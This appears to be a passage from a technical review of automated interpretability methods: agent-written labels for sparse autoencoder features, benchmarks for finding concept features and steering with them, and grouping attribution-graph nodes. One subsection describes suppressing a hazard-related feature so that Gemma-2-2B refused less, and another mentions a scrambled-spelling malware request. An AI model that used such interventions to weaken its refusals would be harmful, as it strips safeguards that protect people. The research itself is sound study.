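The code explanation did better on the p-value and effect size, and the medical one did better on surprisal and the language model's rating. They tied on the other three metrics.

However, of these metrics, only the p-value and effect size compare how strongly the feature activates on matching texts and on controls. By those measures, the evidence for code and equations is very strong, while the medical result misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Medical text could still be a trigger, because the sample was tiny. The reported p-values and effect sizes fit a comparison of about six texts with six others. Only one trigger is well supported, but InterpAgent's rule gives this feature the same flag as one with two confirmed triggers.

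The feature may also have a single trigger that isn't among the labels. Code, equations and hyphenated drug names all contain symbols, so the feature might respond to symbols rather than to any topic. An agent could easily test this guess by comparing the feature's activations on "beta-blocker" and "beta blocker", or by checking whether it activates on an algorithm described in plain English without notation. If medical sentences without symbols, code or equations still activate the feature, medicine is probably a separate meaning.

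### An agent that did no better than Delphi

Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent specifically to correct the mistakes of one-shot labelling. Their LessWrong post, *Automating Interpretability with Agents* (2026), begins with an inspection of Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of a layer-20 Gemma Scope SAE. They wanted each label to cover most activations in one or two short sentences, account for edge cases, have clear boundaries and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen labels (38%) fell short:

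- **Sensitivity (7):** the label was too broad or too narrow.
- **Output features (7):** the label described inputs, but the feature seemed easier to explain by its effect on the next token.
- **Factual errors (2):** one label was "short substrings", for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u".
- **Poor readability (3):** one label took 89 words to describe temporal information in formal event announcements.

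The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and had tools for each of these problems. It could sample examples from the whole activation range, write texts to support or refute a hypothesis, steer the model, save notes and score its draft labels. This worked well in some cases. For example, Delphi had described one feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent correctly found that it responds to nouns related to television. Each investigation cost between $0.39 and $1.70.

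Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared three sets of labels for 27 features. One set came from human interpretability experts, who used Neuronpedia to inspect features, test prompts and steer the model.

| Measure | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
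| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The post's summary gives scores of 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. This exaggerates how far the experts trailed, because 58% is their score on detection alone, while the other two figures are averages over all three metrics. On the same measure, the experts were still about 14 percentage points behind the agent.

### Bad features or bad scores?

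Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the quality of the features limits the scores. If splitting, absorption or polysemanticity leaves a feature with no clean description, even an excellent explainer can't score well. Their evidence, which they call weak, comes partly from comparing features by how much of their activation fell on a single token. The best scores averaged 91.6% for the five most concentrated features and 76.7% for the five most diffuse. The experts also found that weaker activations, which make up over 98% of the total, were much noisier than they expected from the exemplars.

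Even if a ceiling kept anyone from scoring higher, it wouldn't explain why the experts scored so much lower. For one feature, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the experts' label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Both labels cover "so far", so a careful reader should do about as well with either, unless the non-activating passages contain many examples of the two rarer phrases. Haiku, which also did the scoring, therefore probably caused most of the gap by misapplying the longer label.

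Finding rare triggers also raises the test score very little. Suppose that 95 of 100 activating passages contain "so far", five contain one of the other phrases, and none of 100 non-activating passages contains any of them. The short label classifies 195 of the 200 passages correctly, or 97.5%, so a perfect label can score only 2.5 percentage points higher.

Claims about outputs score poorly for a different reason. The experts wrote that another feature anticipates a next token related to applications. Their label scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the feature's inputs scored 85.5%. Detection only tests whether a label predicts activations, so it can't show whether the experts were right about the output.

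EleutherAI had found human and model explanations to be similar, so the low scores here probably came from the detailed labels the experts were asked to write rather than from a lack of skill.

The agent's behaviour also points to a problem with the score. On one feature, it reworded the label 45 times in a row for a 2% gain, without investigating further. It rarely used steering, which didn't improve its scores. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi. Some of that advantage comes from choosing the highest of several noisy scores, but the result still makes it hard to argue that the agent and Delphi had already reached a ceiling.

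Other studies raise similar doubts about scores for whole SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He concluded that researchers shouldn't use two of its metrics, and that the others were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than the field had assumed. This evidence is indirect because neither study compares good and bad labels for the same feature.

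On balance, the experts' results suggest a flawed score more than a ceiling, although both could be real. Functions with known behaviour, like those in FIND, could help separate the two explanations. If a complete and correct description of such a function still scores badly, the score is at fault. If it scores well but careful descriptions of real features don't, the features are a more likely cause.

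An easier test would be to rescore the experts' 27 labels with a stronger model or human readers, using more passages with rare triggers and near misses. Higher scores would suggest that Haiku had misapplied the labels. Labels that describe a feature's effect on outputs need a steering test instead, like the one in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

### Does a feature activate when it should?

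Researchers can also test a feature without using a label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short activating excerpts, asked for ten similar texts, and measured sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activated the feature. In early trials, adding automated labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

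Most of the 2,061 features tested, from a Gemma Scope SAE with a million features, did well. Of the 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth. As a check that GPT-4.1-mini hadn't caused these failures, human raters compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, close to the 83% for texts that had activated the feature.

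Some features therefore limit how accurate any label can be, because no reasonable label could predict which of several near-identical texts will activate them. Such features seem to be uncommon. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite the study as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but these figures don't support that. The true share may be above 6%, because the researchers excluded 79% of the original sample, mainly rare features and those that didn't activate on shortened examples. But average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, so the problem may be less common in the 16,000-feature SAE that Parkhamchuk and Payne used.

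A feature with several meanings can still have high sensitivity. If a feature responds to both code and medicine, its examples will probably include both, and so will the new texts.

A feature's label can also be appealing but wrong. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. When they inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into text with no reasoning, between 45% and 90% of these features became active across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

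For the remaining features, a language model wrote texts that activated them but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of real reasoning that failed to activate them. No feature passed every test. The standard was strict, since a feature counted as a reasoning feature only if it stayed active however the reasoning was worded. But if inserting a word such as "wait" is enough to activate a feature, an agent should label the feature with that word and not with "reasoning".

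### Would another SAE contain the same feature?

A feature may also lack a clean meaning because it is partly an accident of training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They matched features one to one and counted a pair as the same if the two features' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too. The table shows the share of features that met this standard on Gemma-2-2B for two types of SAE.

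| Type of SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |

The SAEs from smaller training runs often reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference SAE, and their automated interpretability scores were sometimes higher. So a feature with a good label score may not reappear in another SAE. In one loosely matched pair of features, the one from the 5-million-token SAE was labeled as medical topics, and the one from the reference was labeled as mathematical expressions and code.

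Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data but not the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights. Two of their three published pairs have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs began with the same starting weights. If so, SAEs with different seeds might match even less.

The paper's review of earlier work cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learned substantially different features. It also cites Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and fall into groups that span similar spaces from one run to the next. A feature that seems meaningless may therefore be one arbitrary direction within a meaningful group, and an agent might do better to describe the whole group.

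### When should an agent refuse to give one label?

An agent should give several labels when each proposed meaning activates the feature in texts without the others, and no shared property explains them all. The evidence for L4_F12773 doesn't yet meet this standard, so the best label for now is "code and equations", with medical text listed as a possible second trigger. In cases of absorption, the agent should keep the general label, list the known exceptions and name the features that are active there instead.

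"No label found" is the right answer when every explanation keeps failing on new text, especially if the feature is also inactive on texts that closely resemble its exemplars. The agent should report what it tested, because further experiments may still reveal a pattern, as they did in *Multi-shot AutoInterp*. Before putting more work into a difficult feature, the agent could check whether a second SAE contains a close match. It shouldn't withhold a label just because several have similar scores, since an insensitive score can produce a tie even when one label is clearly better.

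## Can an agent find the feature for a given concept, and does that feature control the output?

SAGE and FeatureExplainer start with a feature and look for a description. A researcher who wants to know how a model handles Spanish, or dangerous requests, starts with the concept and has to find the matching feature among tens of thousands in a single layer.

"The feature for Spanish" is also ambiguous, because a feature that activates on Spanish text may not make the model write Spanish. Agents are fairly good at finding features that detect a concept, but those features often have little effect on what the model writes.

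### How FeatureFinder searches

InterpAgent, described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, uses a second subagent called FeatureFinder to search for a concept's feature. The core of FeatureFinder is a fixed statistical pipeline, which needs prompts already sorted into groups, such as 500 prompts in each of several languages.

1. FeatureFinder runs every prompt through the target model and builds an activation matrix $A$, in which $A_{i,j}$ is the activation of feature $j$ on prompt $i$. It reduces each prompt to one number per feature, for example by averaging over the last few tokens.
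2. It normalises each prompt's activations, so that prompts with high activations overall don't dominate, and takes logarithms to dampen extreme values.
3. It compresses each prompt's activations to at most 200 numbers, links the prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours, and divides the resulting graph into clusters.
4. For each group and feature, a Wilcoxon rank-sum test compares prompts inside the group with prompts outside it. The test sorts all the prompts by activation and checks whether those in the group rank higher than chance would explain.
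5. A Benjamini–Hochberg correction accounts for the number of tests. With 16,384 features and no correction, a threshold of 0.05 would let through about 820 features by chance alone.
6. FeatureFinder keeps features with a corrected p-value below 0.001 that also pass filters for the size of the difference, including an effect size (Cohen's $d$) above 0.3. The filters are necessary because a trivial difference can be significant when there are many prompts.
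7. A language model screens the remaining candidates for relevance and specificity.

The screening removes nearly all candidate features. In the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, FeatureFinder found 3,394 candidates for Semitic languages and kept 6 (0.2%). For Germanic languages, it found 753 and kept 30 (4.0%), the highest share of any language family. The final choice therefore depends heavily on the language model's judgement. The remaining features were significantly more active on prompts from their own category than on random ones, but this is weak evidence because the search had selected them for that kind of difference.

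It is unclear how the clusters are used. In the main description, the groups being compared are defined by the prompts' labels, but in the list of default settings they are the clusters. The difference matters because the clusters match the labels only loosely. Agreement was 0.315 for 20 languages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 17 languages and fewer prompts, the default settings produced 271 clusters, and agreement was 0.024.

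FeatureFinder did better on a test with a partly known answer. Researchers had traced by hand how a small transformer trained on Python code closes quotation marks, and identified four important neurons. FeatureFinder found two of them. One that it missed responds to both single and double quotes, and this kind of search can find only neurons that respond differently to the two groups of prompts it compares.

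### Suppressing a safety-related feature

In InterpAgent's safety case study, a user asked for a feature related to one kind of hazardous content. FeatureFinder compared sensitive prompts with matched harmless ones. It favoured candidates that gave stable results under small changes to the prompts, rather than candidates that merely tracked particular words.

InterpAgent then suppressed the top candidate's direction in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. Refusal weakened on a sensitive prompt, but the model still followed harmless instructions and refused an unrelated illicit request. The developers withheld the feature's number and the details of the intervention.

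The two controls are useful because a strong intervention can damage a model's behaviour in general. But the published example covers only a few prompts and includes no comparison with a random direction of the same size. The result also has two possible explanations. The feature may signal danger to whatever part of the model produces refusals, or suppressing it may stop the model from recognising the topic. The second explanation would be less likely if the model, with the feature suppressed, still gave sensible answers to harmless questions about the same topic.

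Suppressing a feature tests whether the model needs it for some behaviour, while amplifying it tests whether the feature is enough to produce that behaviour. One InterpAgent experiment amplified a feature for Spanish and Hispanic culture. The base model normally continued "Hello, my name is" with Michael from the University of Iowa. After amplification, it wrote about Carlos, who was going to study at the University of Costa Rica.

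### Twenty tasks and 131,072 features

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of search on a larger scale. Each of its 20 tasks pairs a concept, such as Portuguese, cats, tax filing or clinical symptoms, with a layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The tasks cover 17 concepts, three of which are tested at both of the layers used. The agent must submit the one feature, out of 131,072 in that layer's SAE, that best represents the concept.

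The agent writes its own test texts, called probes, and can send up to 64 at a time. It can get back either a list of the most active features or the activations of particular features it chooses to compare. An agent looking for a Portuguese-language feature might send a Portuguese sentence, a Spanish translation and an English sentence about Portugal. The interface measures only activations, so the agent can't try steering with a feature before submitting it.

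Tan and colleagues then test the feature on texts the agent has never seen. For each concept, eight texts express it, eight are easily confused with it and four are unrelated. They also compare the feature with a reference feature for the same concept, which they call the Expert. The three scores are

$$\text{Rank} = 100\cdot\frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad \text{Selectivity} = 100\cdot\max(0,\; 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1),$$

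$$\text{Steering} = 100\cdot\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{T_f - \max(T_{\text{base}},\, T_{\text{random}})}{4}\right).$$

The rank score is based on sorting all 131,072 features by their activation on each text that expresses the concept. The submitted feature's average position is $r_f$, and the Expert's is $r_{\text{exp}}$. AUROC is the probability that a text expressing the concept activates the feature more than a control text does. For steering, GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the model's output expresses the concept. The average rating is $T_f$ with the feature amplified, $T_{\text{base}}$ with no intervention, and $T_{\text{random}}$ with a random direction of the same size.

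GPT-5.6 Sol's feature for Portuguese shows how the scores combine. Its average position was 642.625, while the Expert's was 13, so its rank score was

$$100\cdot\frac{2 \times 13}{642.625 + 13} \approx 3.97.$$

Every Portuguese text activated Sol's feature more than every control did, so AUROC was 1 and selectivity was 100. Steering raised the average rating from 0 to 3.55, for a score of $100 \times 3.55/4 = 88.75$. Sol's overall score, the mean of its rank, selectivity and steering scores, was 64.24. The Expert scored 95.00 overall, although its steering score was slightly lower than Sol's, at 85. Sol lost most of its points on rank, even though its feature was, on average, in the top 0.5% of the dictionary.

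Ten agents attempted every task three times. The table shows the average scores of six of them.

| | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 85.56 | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.41 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.04 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.93 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
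| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.28 | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.27 | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The top three agents are too close to rank, since their overall scores differ by less than one point and the standard deviation between runs was up to 2.2 points. More importantly, the best agent came within about 6 points of the Expert on selectivity, but no agent came within 26 points on steering.

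### Good experiments, misread results

The agents often designed sensible tests. While looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that activated at 32.92 on a sentence about a cat. It then tested the candidate on "Copycat killer" (44.00) and "Catalytic converter" (24.54), concluded that the candidate was detecting the letters "cat", and chose the Expert feature instead.

Sol was similarly careful with Portuguese. Its first lists of the 80 most active features didn't include the feature it eventually chose, which it found after extending the lists to 500. It also tested whether the feature responded to connected text or just to Portuguese words. Lengthening a short thank-you into a full sentence raised the activation from 1.01 to 8.48, while a list of Portuguese words reached only 2.58.

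But agents sometimes ignored what their own tests showed. On one Portuguese run, Opus 5 compared the same passage in three languages, and its chosen feature activated more strongly on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). It submitted the feature anyway, and the steering score was 0.

GLM-5.2 confused a format with a concept when it was asked to find a feature for clinical symptoms. It sensibly wrote a control text that gave a patient's age, job, family and drinking habits but no symptoms. Its candidate feature had an activation of 70.25 on this text, which suggests that the feature responds to the style of medical records, but GLM-5.2 dismissed the result as negligible. When Tan and colleagues amplified the feature and asked the model under study to introduce itself, it described a 32-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes.

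More searching didn't reliably help. Kimi K3 scored higher than Sol, although it wrote an average of 39 texts per investigation and Sol wrote 115. Agents chose the same feature in all three runs on only 20% to 55% of tasks. They also often found the Expert feature but didn't choose it. In 27 of its 60 investigations, Opus 5 measured the Expert directly and then chose another feature.

### Why a detector may not steer

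SAE training does not optimize for a feature's effect on the output, so a feature whose encoder detects a concept may have a decoder direction that does little to make the model write about that concept.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly reflect the text the model has read, from output features, which mainly influence what it writes next. They first find the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculate

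$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}.$$

Here $r$ is the rank of the listed token that the model ranks highest, $p$ is that token's probability, and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size.

One feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school" rather than "primary", as if "primary" had been the previous word. The feature apparently represents the word the model has just read, which later layers use to predict what usually follows. By contrast, a feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model continue "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess.

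In a sample of 100 features per layer from two Gemma 2 models, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third. SAEScientist-Bench uses layers 9 and 20 of a 42-layer model, both in the first half, so good steering features may be scarce in its tasks. Some do exist, such as the Portuguese Expert in layer 9, and the output score can miss effects that spread over many words, such as a change of language.

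Arad and colleagues improved steering by removing features with low output scores. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, this raised the average score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (a 1.9-fold gain) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (1.2-fold). The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the SAE scores AxBench originally reported. Plain prompting still scored higher, at about 1.07. Filtering also can't help with a concept if none of the concept's features pass.

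Statistical searches like FeatureFinder's can also select features that steer poorly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour consistently gave suboptimal steering across several methods and tasks. One reason may be feature splitting, where several features share a concept. Amplifying one of them may produce only part of the effect, and SAEScientist-Bench allows only one feature.

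A removal test that finds little effect doesn't prove that a feature has no role, because other features may compensate for the one removed. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. Deleting such features significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 layers tested across seven combinations of model and SAE. In early layers, the deletion disrupted later processing, while in late layers it changed the output directly. But with one family of SAEs, LlamaScope, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, so a result from one family may not hold for another.

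### What the Expert score represents

The Expert is a set of features, and its score doesn't show how well a person would do with the agents' tools and the same hidden tests. The cat feature came from a steering preset on Neuronpedia. For the other tasks, Tan and colleagues chose candidates using 12 texts, then checked them on the same 20 texts they later used to score the agents. The Expert's selectivity of 98.92 therefore partly reflects how its features were chosen, and its rank score is 100 by definition.

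The agents' probes suggest that the Portuguese Expert is less selective than its perfect score implies. It activated at 33.67 on an English description of the Portuguese language, higher than on either of the two Portuguese passages in the same test. In another agent's test, it reached 45.58 on a French passage about Brazil and only 10.02 on a Portuguese sentence. Sol reasonably preferred a feature that was inactive on the English description, but the benchmark gave that feature a rank score of 3.97.

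The steering comparison is also uneven. Each Expert feature is steered at a fixed strength. For any other feature, the researchers try several strengths on five prompts, discard those that produce incoherent text, and keep the one that best produces keywords for the concept. This could favour the agents, because the strength is chosen to suit their feature. It could also count against them, because the coherence check, which Expert features don't have to pass, can force a weaker intervention.

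The task on real estate listings shows how much this could matter. The Expert scored 39.4 on steering, while two features chosen by agents scored 90.0 and 94.4. The Expert's outputs also followed the original instructions poorly, averaging 0.5 out of 4, so its fixed strength may have been unsuitable. However, 32.5% and 52.5% of the outputs from the agents' features were incoherent or badly repetitive, which the steering score doesn't directly penalise.

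Some results also suggest that GPT-4o was an unreliable judge. It rated each output separately for how well it expressed the concept and how well it followed the instruction, but the two ratings for Sol's Portuguese feature were identical on 19 of 20 prompts. On a prompt to explain an HTTP request, Sol's feature and the Expert both produced answers almost entirely in Portuguese, but GPT-4o gave them 2.5 and 4, respectively, for expressing Portuguese. Its ratings seem to mix an answer's language with its quality. Tan and colleagues leave a check against human ratings to future work.

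These problems make the size of the steering gap uncertain, but they probably don't explain the whole gap. On the 13 tasks where every agent chose something other than the Expert feature at least once, those alternative features had average steering scores between 9.5 and 20.4. Much of the agents' success at steering therefore seems to have come from rediscovering the Expert features.

The agents might do much better if they could steer the model before submitting. Taking the best of Grok 4.6's three attempts at each task would raise its steering score from 31.47 to 46.00. That figure is optimistic because the final scores are used to pick the best attempt, but it shows that Grok 4.6 had often found a better steering feature in another run and couldn't tell which one it was.

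## Can the steps of a multi-step computation be grouped and named automatically?

The agents in SAEScientist-Bench searched for one feature at a time. But even a one-word answer from a language model can depend on hundreds of features in many layers, and explaining the answer means working out how those features influenced one another. An attribution graph records these influences for one prompt. Grouping and naming its features by hand can take an hour or two per graph. Three automated methods now do much of this work. Interventions on the groups they form often have the expected effect, but the names they give the groups are less reliable.

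### A replacement model made of features

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described the version of the method on which most later work builds. They first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

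$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero.

Features that span layers make the graph simpler. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. The result is easier to read, but if the original model really does pass this information from layer to layer, the simpler graph misrepresents the model's computation.

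Replacing the real MLP outputs with their reconstructions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model and a transcoder with 10 million features, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. This match rate is too low for studying a particular answer, so the researchers also build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction as an "error node". They also fix the attention patterns and the numbers the model uses to rescale its vectors at their values from the original run. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly on that prompt, but it may reach this output in a different way.

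### Nodes, edges and pruning

The graph has four types of node: active features, input tokens, error nodes and possible next tokens. Because of the freezing, each node's direct effect on a later one is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, and $w_{s\to t}$ is how much each unit of that activation adds to the target's input, counting every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum $h_t$ is the target's total input before the threshold.

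In an example with invented numbers, a Texas feature receives input from a Dallas feature with activation 5 and weight 0.8, a "state" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.5, and an error node that contributes −0.5. The edges are 4, 1 and −0.5, so the total input is 4.5, mostly from the Dallas feature.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges that matter most for the output. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

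$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I.$$

In the example, the Dallas feature supplies $4/5.5$, or 73%, of the Texas feature's scaled input. If the Texas feature supplied half the input to the output "Austin", the Dallas feature would have an influence of about 0.36 on that output through this path.

With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes but reduces the explained behaviour by only 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, the default left 55 nodes and a more lenient setting left 236.

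### What the graph leaves out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what information moved between tokens, but not why an attention head moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that attention heads found it by attending to whatever followed "Aunt" last time. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right option.

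Error nodes create a second gap, because nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. When the researchers asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features related to refusal but not what had activated those features.

The graph also omits inactive features by default. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. If the model invents an answer, the crucial fact may be that a "can't answer" feature stayed off, which a graph of active features doesn't show.

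Even the edges that appear in the graph are hypotheses about the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated one feature and measured the effect on another, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The local replacement model as a whole predicted the effects of an intervention reasonably well one layer later, but its errors grew considerably over later layers.

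### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers inspected the features in the graph and grouped those with related meanings into supernodes. Some were "say X" features, which make the model more likely to write X. One path ran from the "Dallas" supernode to "Texas" and then to "say Austin". Another ran from "capital" to "say a capital" and then to "say Austin". The graph also showed evidence of a shortcut, so the two-step computation was only part of how the model reached its answer.

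They then tested these paths in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model write something other than a capital. In the most specific test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

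Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups and labels before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust their choices to fit the results. The example is still favourable, since they estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Why people group features by hand

Grouping is necessary partly because of feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. A step that a person would describe as "say 'during'" therefore involves different features on different prompts.

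The right groups also depend on the prompt. In the acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. The researchers grouped them because only the initial "D" mattered for the acronym. For another prompt, they put a polysemantic feature in a "Michael Jordan" supernode because its response to Jordan was the relevant one, although it was more active on the word "synergy".

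Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by their decoder directions or their connections in the attribution graph, but neither approach produced all the groupings they needed. They also found human labels more reliable than automated ones. Tools for making these graphs have since become widely available. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* builds them and runs interventions on their features. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended the method. Grouping and labelling features became the slow part of the analysis once graphs were easy to produce.

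### ADAG: grouping neurons by causes and effects

Arora and colleagues designed ADAG to automate both the grouping and the naming. They build their graphs from MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. For each prompt, they add up the scores of the five most likely next tokens and keep the neurons that contribute more than 0.5% of that total.

ADAG describes each neuron on each prompt with an attribution profile, which consists of two lists. The first estimates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, using the formula from the researchers' study of distant triggers. The second estimates the neuron's contribution to the score $y_j$ of each likely next token $j$:

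$$\mathrm{Contrib}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m},$$

where $m$ is the neuron's activation. The profile can therefore capture causes and effects many tokens away.

To compare two neurons on prompt $c$, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists, and replaces negative values with zero. If the results are $u_c$ and $v_c$, the overall similarity is

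$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,u_c\,v_c}{u_c + v_c}.$$

$C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts on which both neurons appear in the graph. The fraction is the harmonic mean of the two similarities, so it is high only if both are high.

Take two neurons and a prompt with two relevant input tokens, "state" and "Dallas", and two possible answers, "Austin" and "Houston". These numbers are invented:

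| | "state" | "Dallas" | "Austin" | "Houston" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The input similarity is $(3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3)/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$, and the output similarity is 0.6. Their harmonic mean is $2 \times 0.96 \times 0.6/1.56 \approx 0.74$. If the similarity on a second prompt is 0.50, the overall value is 0.62. A third prompt on which only one of the neurons appears would not change the overall value.

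Suppose instead that neuron 2 lowers the score of "Austin", with a contribution of −0.6. The output similarity becomes −0.6, which ADAG replaces with zero, so the harmonic mean is also zero. An ordinary average of 0.96 and −0.6 would be 0.18, leaving a weak link between neurons that have opposite effects on the score. A cluster that contained both would be hard to label, and the effects of steering it would partly cancel out.

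### From similarities to clusters

ADAG then applies spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network. It adds up each neuron's similarities, places the totals on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and calculates

$$L = I - D^{-1/2}\,S\,D^{-1/2}.$$

The eigenvectors of $L$ with the $k$ smallest eigenvalues give every neuron $k$ coordinates, and strongly linked neurons tend to be close together. The k-means algorithm then divides these points into $k$ clusters, which become the supernodes.

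Arora and colleagues compared this method with several alternatives on questions about state capitals. With 64 clusters, 0.0% of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, versus 10.3% when they applied k-means directly to the profiles. The clusters were also much more even in size.

However, the boundaries between clusters were not sharp. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer neurons are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, was only 0.19 with 64 clusters and 0.07 with 16. The researchers chose the number of clusters by hand, using 64 for capitals and 20 for a later experiment, and this number affects whether "Dallas" and "Texas" appear as two steps or one.

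### How good are ADAG's labels?

To name a cluster, ADAG averages its neurons' profiles and adapts the explainer and simulator method from Bills and colleagues. Two fine-tuned Llama 8B models describe and simulate how much each input token matters to the cluster, and Claude Haiku 4.5 describes and simulates the cluster's effects on possible next tokens. ADAG generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest simulation score. Claude Opus 4.6 then combines the input and output descriptions into a short label.

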